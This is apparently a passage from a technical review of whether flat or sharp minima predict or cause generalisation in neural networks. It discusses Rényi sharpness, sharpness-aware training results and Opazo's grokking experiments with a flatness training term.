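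Zhang and colleagues report that Rényi sharpness correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap than ordinary sharpness, adaptive sharpness and several other measures did. They tested ResNets and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. However, in each case they show the order α with the highest correlation, so they chose α using the same generalisation gaps it was meant to predict. They also give a rule that uses the shape of the curvature spectrum to predict whether α should be above or below 1, and it agreed with the best choice in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. A fairer test would use this rule to fix α in advance and then apply it to new networks.

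*An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* describes earlier work that compared two signals for predicting when networks begin to generalise, and only relative flatness predicted it consistently. But *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* finds that in synthetic classification tasks, tighter boundaries between the classes made solutions sharper even when they generalised perfectly. Some tasks need a function that changes quickly, and a flatter network would be worse at them.

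### Does flatness cause good performance?

Rescaling a network's weights can change ordinary sharpness enormously without changing any prediction, so ordinary sharpness cannot by itself cause good or bad performance. A cause must be a property of the function that the network computes. Invariant measures are meant to capture such a property, but making the function flatter will usually change its other properties too, which makes the effect of flatness hard to isolate in an experiment.

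Correlation studies are especially prone to confounding, since batch size, learning rate and weight decay can all affect test error other than through flatness. Adding a flatness term to the training objective is a more direct test. Zhang and colleagues did this with a version of Rényi sharpness. On Tiny ImageNet, test accuracy was 59.6 per cent with ordinary training, 60.7 with SAM, 62.6 with adaptive SAM and 63.3 with their method. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, ordinary training reached 81.5 per cent and the other three methods reached between 83.5 and 83.7. These gains make a causal role for flatness more likely. But the method estimates curvature from gradients instead of computing it, and it changes the path of training as well as the flatness of the result, so the gains may have another cause.

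In 2025, Ting Han and colleagues used the quantity B as a training term to test whether flatness is necessary for generalisation. They studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it predicts well on new data. Opazo shows that the term's effect depends on how a network stores its weights as well as on what it predicts. Across 45 pairs of networks that made the same predictions but stored their last-layer weights differently, a single training step with the B term made every pair disagree. In five ResNets, the largest difference in a predicted probability after that step was at least 0.99. Opazo had made B 100 times larger in one network of each pair, whereas in ordinary ResNets the dependence on weight storage raised B by only 10 to 12 per cent at the start and by less later. When Opazo subtracted the mean weight vector, the paired networks continued to agree.

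In a separate test, Opazo kept B about 100 times higher in one network of each pair throughout training, without changing the function it computed. In all five pairs, both networks began to generalise at the same time, so the value of B alone does not determine when generalisation begins.

In longer runs on CIFAR-10, networks trained with the B term were on average 10.6 percentage points less accurate than the controls. They gained 11.9 points after Opazo removed the term and changed the optimiser settings as planned. The intervention can therefore reduce accuracy on new data. Evidence that sharpness itself blocks generalisation would also require the networks to memorise the training data while their test accuracy stayed at least ten points behind. Three of the five runs memorised the data without reaching that gap, and the other two reached the gap without memorising. With the corrected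 versions of B, only one or two runs in five met both conditions. Opazo concludes that these experiments leave open whether relative flatness is necessary for generalisation.
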